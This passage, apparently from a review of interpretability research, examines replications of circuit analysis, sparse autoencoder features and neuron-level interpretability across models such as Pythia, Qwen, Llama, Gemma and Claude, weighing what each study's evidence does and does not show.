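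The counts for the two families are not directly comparable. Removing a shared set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six query heads, half of those in the layer, whereas removing one head in Pythia-1.4B disables a sixteenth of a layer. If each removal in Qwen2.5 takes out one shared set, as Venkatesh's explanation implies, the counts can be compared as shares of all the sets in a model. This reverses the result for induction, where the share is about 6% in Pythia-1.4B and 11% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and for indirect object identification, where it is about 0.5% in Pythia and 2% in Qwen2.5. Only factual recall remains more concentrated in Qwen2.5, at about 2% compared with 13% in Pythia. That result also depends on which facts are tested. With all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, including harder ones, four removals were enough instead of 93.

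Researchers can avoid the problem by intervening on each query head separately, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does. That study also patches randomly chosen heads outside the circuit, and attributes an effect to the circuit only if it is larger than the effect of patching the random heads.

The first-layer result may have come from disrupting the model in general rather than a circuit for facts, because every later layer depends on the first. The most important head for indirect object identification was also in the first layer in both of the larger Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh's controls do not rule out general disruption, because they removed heads in other layers. Testing whether the same removal also makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary text would help settle this.

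Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so the study cannot isolate the effect of attention type or size. Isolating attention type would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. According to Venkatesh, most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar, so outsiders who choose Pythia or GPT-2 as a stand-in may get findings that fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to size. This risk remains even if attention type turns out to be the wrong explanation.

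### Circuits in models with 70 billion parameters

Google DeepMind ran an early test at much larger scale. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how the company's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, when answering multiple-choice questions, gets from the content of the right answer to its letter.

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. On multiple-choice questions, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct contribution to the correct letter's score. When the activations of all 45 were patched from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. Some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Other heads supply them with information about which answer is right.

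Finding these heads was easier than explaining them. The researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should also work when random letters replace A, B, C and D. With random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so the explanation was only partly right.

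The standard methods worked at 70 billion parameters, but a replication in a smaller Chinchilla model would have been impossible. On multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about what guessing would give, compared with 68% for the largest. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability appeared only at scale because such questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is hard. A small model trained on more of them might have been a suitable test case.

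Researchers have since traced heads in open models of the same size. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that attend to the list items that meet a condition, such as being a fruit. When the researchers patched a head's query from one prompt into another with a different list and condition, the head attended to the items in the new list that met the old condition.

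### Models trained to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to have simple circuits from the start. They forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

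The models learned Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The complete circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit averages over the context to track how deeply lists are nested. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that very long lists would cause the model to make errors.

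*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the work with new code, small models and simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones, although the advantage was less consistent on one of the three tasks. But the method for extracting circuits also found one for a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. That circuit reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with around 10 nodes for similar performance on the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

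Drori also ran the extraction 100 times on a two-name task, using only examples in which the names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-gender example wrong, while the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. Those circuits therefore cannot be what the model was using. The replication supports the claim that sparse training produces smaller circuits, but it casts doubt on whether the extracted circuits show how the model works.

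Evidence that does not depend on this extraction method also favours sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed individual weights, had a language model describe when each one mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 0.4% of those from Pythia-70M. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training data, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

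Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, describes going further as still challenging. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained larger sparse models, including one with about 416 million parameters, of which a quarter, roughly 104 million, could be nonzero. But that model is far less sparse than OpenAI's, and Sheng and Fu's models learned only to choose steps in simple synthetic proofs. Whether their sparse and dense models appeared to share attention heads depended heavily on how Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a newer design that limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. The model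 has only five layers and was trained on short children's stories.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. The researchers therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. In a preliminary test on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark.

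## Sparse features from Claude 3 Sonnet to Llama 3.1

Instead of training a simpler model, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an existing one. Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and reported that the resulting features were interpretable and could be used to change the model's answers. Other researchers have since tested whether the technique produces similar results in open models.

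### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one token after a given layer, and rebuilds it from a few entries in a large dictionary. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a value. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its value:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ turns negative or small values into zero, so most features are inactive on any one token. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

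L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature values times a constant λ, which penalizes using many features. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. TopK autoencoders, for instance, keep only the k largest values.

Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6), the offsets are zero, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can build x from the first two, with values 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with value 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The dictionary has more directions than x has dimensions because, under the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

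Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a version in which the interpretability score is the share of these predictions that are correct. The description depends only on the inputs that activate the feature, so it is not evidence of how the feature affects the output.

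Researchers test the effect on the output by clamping, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value α. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) set out in *Steering LLMs?*, following Anthropic, they run the decoder with the new value and add back the original reconstruction error, x − x̂. Everything except the clamped feature cancels:

x' = x + (α − z_f) d_f

Here z_f is the feature's original value and d_f is its direction. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering along d_f, with a strength that depends on z_f. In the example, clamping the third feature from its original value of 2 to 5 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to x and moves it to (3, 4).

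### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They claimed that the autoencoders produce interpretable features and that these features can steer what the model writes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) made both claims for a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and were trained on the residual stream in the middle of the model.

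*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reviews the Anthropic team's findings. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others on errors in code or on "sycophantic praise". Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. When the team clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum value and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

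Larger dictionaries divided concepts more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The team believed that even 34 million features were orders of magnitude short of a complete set.

### The replication on Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues tested both claims in January 2026. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a public set of autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini labeled the features.

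The researchers first looked for a feature as clear as the Golden Gate Bridge one and chose a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, its activation rose with each level. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With a steering strength of 2, it wrote about coffee. A strength of −2 removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian product that Swedes have at breakfast. Three more abstract features, for sadness, hypothetical phrases and lists, also behaved as their labels implied.

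Other features did not:

| Label (layer) | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| References to coffee (29) | Text containing "coffin"; steering at −20 | Active on "coff" in either word; the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences (18) | Text about photography; steering at −10 | Active on photographic exposure; the model avoided the word there too |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee (18) | Changing the surrounding words | Active after "cup of" and "drank", even with "poison"; inactive on "coffee" alone |
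| Mentions of tennis (16) | "My favorite sport is", at strengths 1 and 2 | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health (15) | "My favorite drink is", at strengths 5, 6 and 8 | Coffee at 5; hot tea at 6 and 8, with coffee only later |
| Pigeons and airborne topics (18) | "An example for a bird is", at strengths 2, 5 and 10 | American robin each time |

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Ronge and colleagues describe this as a qualitative impression, because they lacked the resources to measure it.

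The researchers also found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label across the 32 layers. Three had the identical label "references to coffee" but differed in what activated them and how they steered the model. Layer 18 alone had five coffee features. For each, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "Cold brew" for the drinks feature. The intended feature was the most active of the five on only two of the five sets. Some labels were plainly wrong. For example, a feature labelled as about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

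The replication is good evidence that such failures exist and are easy to find, but it does not show how common they are, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for anyone who wants to rely on the method for safety.

The steering examples are weaker evidence than the activation examples because each shows a single continuation of at most 70 tokens from one random seed. The model sampled its words at random from a probability distribution, so weak steering could change which word was drawn without making that word more likely. The switch from baseball to soccer at strength 1 may be an example of this.

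### Whether Llama is indicative of Claude

Ronge and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that similar training leads different models to similar features, and therefore took their results to be indicative of Claude. Their successes hardly depend on this assumption, because those results support a claim about the method, not about Claude.

The failures depend much more on the assumption, because they may come from Llama or from these particular dictionaries. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about a thousand times as many features as each Llama dictionary, so it might well have separated hazardous exposure from photographic exposure, as it separated the parts of San Francisco. The "coffin" example comes from layer 29 of 32, whereas Anthropic studied only the middle of its model.

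Still, Anthropic's own researchers reported similar problems. Bricken and colleagues did not believe that each of their features stood for exactly one concept. In a later Anthropic study of steering and social bias, Durmus and colleagues advised treating automated labels as hypotheses. They found that steering features labeled as related to discrimination did not always change discrimination predictably.

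A stricter test would match individual features in Llama with individual features in Claude. Even someone with access to both models would struggle to do this, because two dictionaries for the same model do not match. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then matched the two dictionaries' features one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.

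The study measured similarity by the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. In an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

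Many features found in only one of the two dictionaries were not noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the second dictionary was unrelated. Failing to find a concept in one dictionary therefore does not show that the model lacks it.

The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of the older type, had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Shared seeds can make features look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, had started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another group was able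 to match features between neighbouring layers.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a milder interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while most of the others respond to rare surface patterns in the text and matter little individually. Groups of unstable features also span similar regions of activation space across seeds, although each dictionary divides those regions differently. So it makes more sense to compare two models by their stable features, or by whole regions, than by complete lists of features.

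### Dictionaries for random networks

An interpretable feature may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this "dead salmon" objection to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Some randomised versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a separate control, the trained model received fresh noise in place of each token, so no word had a consistent representation.

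For each autoencoder, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 randomly chosen features and used the labels to identify the tokens that activated each feature. The scores were similar for trained and randomised models, and far better for both than for the noise control.

As with the probes on randomised copies of BERT, much of this may come from the input text. A random network still represents the word "trainers" consistently, so a feature can activate only on that word and get an accurate label. More generally, suppose the input is a sparse mixture of ingredients, Dz, where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is still a sparse mixture because z is unchanged. An autoencoder can therefore find sparse structure that the network has only passed along from the input.

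Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate labels. In the randomised models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens. They conclude that a good average score does not show that a feature reflects learned computation, but they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

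Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. On Gemma 2 2B, they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

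The limited-movement version is less random than it sounds, because a direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target originally at right angles to it.

Their test on artificial data avoided this ambiguity because the true features were known. They mixed 3,200 features into vectors of 100 numbers, with some features much more common than others. Each of the four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, at least if real activations resemble these mixtures.

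### Comparison with simple baselines

If the features are useful, they should also compete with methods that use less compute to find and steer concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench* to test this on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. They took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of Gemma Scope features and had a language model write example texts for each concept.

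One baseline was the difference in means. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It requires labelled examples, here 144 per concept, but no dictionary.

The detection score was the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall steering score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows averages over the four layers.

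| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The labels caused much of the poor detection performance. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and chose whichever feature best separated the example texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, though counting words worked about as well. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily produce it.

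### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly promote certain words in the output, and few do both. In Gemma 2, input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features dominated the last third. Automated labels describe what activates a feature, so they are a poor guide to which features will steer the model.

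The researchers proposed an output score that takes one extra run of the model per feature. They first project the feature's direction onto the vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and record the rank r and probability p of the highest-ranked of those tokens. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the score is the increase in

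(1 − r/|V|) × p

caused by the amplification. A feature scores highly if amplifying it makes the model likely to write the words it seems to stand for.

Arad and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter model on AxBench's concepts, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. They got steering scores of 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, where Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for autoencoders. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement.

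Only part of this improvement comes from choosing better features. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark with no filter, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they used different instructions and a different judge. Compared with their own rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filter also removed the concepts whose features scored poorly, while the published scores for other methods covered all the concepts. The result shows that some features steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them, but not that autoencoders can steer towards any concept a user might choose. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07 in both layers.

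Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering then scored close to LoRA on several of the sites but remained below prompting. As with the output score, they tested only the features that did best in their selection process.

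Steering strength may also become easier to choose. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the spacing of directions in a dictionary partly predicts how strongly researchers have to steer a feature to get a given effect, though the prediction was weaker in deep layers.

### Labels in larger models

The problems with labels also occur in larger models. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and a newer collection of autoencoders. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so Karne could change the script while keeping the words the same.

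Karne first recorded which features were active at the end of each of 300 sentences, then measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences. This supports Anthropic's report of features that respond to meaning across languages. The pattern also held in Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.1 8B.

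Karne then selected features whose labels described content and which were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase. These features were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. Some of that gap comes from the selection, because the English paraphrase reworded a sentence Karne had used to choose the features. The selection does not explain why they were inactive on Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as on the same words in Latin script. Someone monitoring a model with a feature labelled "deception" could miss deception in a language that was rare in the model's training data.

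### Which parts of the claim survived

Both of Anthropic's claims hold in open models in the modest form Anthropic stated. Sparse autoencoders produce features that people can recognise, and clamping some of them changes the output as expected. The evidence does not support choosing a feature by its label and trusting it to detect or steer that concept. Anyone who wants to use a feature this way needs to test it first, on the kinds of text and at the steering strengths they plan to use.

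The more ambitious hope, which Paulo and Belrose trace to earlier papers, was to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie. This hope has held up worst, because the list depends on the random seed and the usual quality scores don't show whether it is right. No outside experiment has tested the particular features reported in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature still comes only from Anthropic.

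## Whether single neurons can be interpreted

Researchers train feature dictionaries because they expect a model's individual neurons to be uninterpretable. This expectation came largely from work on a toy model, an early image classifier and a one-layer language model. In 2025 and 2026, several teams re-examined neurons in larger open models and found them much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. This matters to anyone checking frontier claims on a small budget, because they can study neurons using only the model's weights, without training a dictionary.

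### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. Their model has to squeeze a list of feature values, x, into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the model uses for one feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x'. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs.

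Suppose a model has three features, two dimensions and no offsets. It could give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignore feature 3, or it could space all three directions evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With the evenly spaced directions, if only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, then h is (1, 0). Reading h along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to 0, so the model recovers all three features perfectly. If features 1 and 2 are both on, with values of 1, then h is (0.5, 0.87) and the model recovers each of them as 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference.

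| Features that are on | Error if all three share the space | Error if the model ignores feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

If each feature is on independently with probability p, the expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ with sharing and p without it. Sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to about 0.004 when features are on 5% of the time, but raises it from 0.8 to about 1.7 when they are on 80% of the time. The two errors are equal when features are on about 46% of the time.

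Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are often off. They gave a network two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always on, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes another version for general readers, in which the network had 30 neurons for 400 features.

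The toy model showed that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse. It could not show how much superposition a language model contains, because the researchers chose the features and their sparsity. It also provides limited evidence about neurons, because rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the two numbers in h need not line up with features even without superposition. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer as well. In that version, the neurons mixed more features as the inputs became sparser.

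Some neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes how dictionary learning split that model's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Researchers who trained simple classifiers on the neurons of other language models found clear examples of both superposition and neurons with a single meaning.

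### Circuits built from neurons

The first challenge came in November 2025 from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of dictionary features. They argued that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

Those comparisons had used the MLP's output, after a matrix had blended all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used each neuron's activation before the blending. The MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons during training. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also replaced the usual method of estimating how much each neuron contributes to an answer, which is noisy in deep models, with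 one that needs a single backward pass instead of ten.

The approach was tested on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons were ranked on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and all but the top neurons were held at their average activation. On 40 new pairs, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference for the right verb. Without those neurons, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits of the same size made from sparse autoencoder features did no better.

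This is strong evidence that a few neurons carry the difference between singular and plural. The rest of the network, held at its averages, still supplies everything the two versions have in common, so the result does not show that 200 neurons can produce the sentence on their own.

Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which Lindsey and colleagues had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas through an internal step that represents Texas. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, rescaling the neurons changed the model's top answer as expected. When the researchers turned down the "Texas" group,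 for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

The researchers knew Haiku's six categories before they sorted their own neurons, so the match between the groups is weak evidence. The interventions are much better evidence that language models can answer such questions in two internal steps. Arora and colleagues did not measure how many functions each neuron has. They relied on existing automated descriptions, each chosen from 20 candidates because it best predicted when its neuron would be active. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

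Work of this kind can be done in very little time. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a forum post about a project that took roughly 20 hours, reports that the most influential neurons in Gemma 2 2B often had recognisable roles, such as tracking an entity. According to the post, it is uncertain how well this result generalises.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Nick Cammarata helped find the original examples of mixed neurons in InceptionV1 while at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability products. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that Cammarata and the rest of the field had misread those examples.

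In one influential example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought this combination stored the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. According to a summary by Newsroom America (2026) of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars responds to both because they share a V shape.

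Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99% to 100% in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the toy model is right, a network short of room should pack unrelated things together, but the smaller networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is the most direct evidence against the superposition account, but it comes from an image classifier, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

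Earlier interpretability figures for language models were low. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, and that an OpenAI project of the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, however, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

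A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In Qwen3 and most other recent models, activations can take either sign, so each neuron has two poles, and the audits count them separately. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two clean poles. If the 90% figure applied to each pole independently, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still differ.

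The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron a mixture. Cammarata counts them as one job with offshoots and believes most apparent mixing arises this way. But a determined rater can connect almost any two phrases in a few steps. Asking raters to look for links between phrases that activate different neurons would show how often they find a connection by chance.

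Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices, especially on how much of a neuron's weaker activity an audit examines. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on November 10, 2026. Its lead author, Curt Tigges, had also led the 2024 study that tracked circuits through the Pythia models. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

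The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then defined a neuron's functions by the circuits it takes part in. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons have mixed functions.

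Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each one. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Simulation: a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the predicted values into the network undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
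- Synthesis: a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score overstates how useful the descriptions would be for monitoring. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 50 wrongly and one correctly. The simulation and synthesis tests are harder to pass with a vague description, so they are better evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons do.

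A high score also does not show that neurons are easier to describe than other directions. If a random mixture of neurons had equally tidy modes, the tidiness would come from the text or the method of grouping, much as Heap and colleagues got good labels from randomised networks. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes for this reason. The detection score uses random text as its baseline, so it does not compare neurons with other directions.

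### Anthropic's two posts

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published two posts by Jasmine Shone, who did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Lisa Dunlap. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they revisited three objections to interpreting single neurons: one neuron is active on unrelated inputs, a model represents the same concept differently from layer to layer, and facts are spread over many neurons. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output.

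A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" in two prompts that have little in common, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

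They read these vectors with the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates a model's intermediate states into words by estimating how small changes in those states affect later processing. The tool averages this estimate over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version of the lens. If the original lens misses a neuron's second concept, the neuron will seem to represent fewer concepts than it does, so the 1% estimate would be worth repeating with the improved version.

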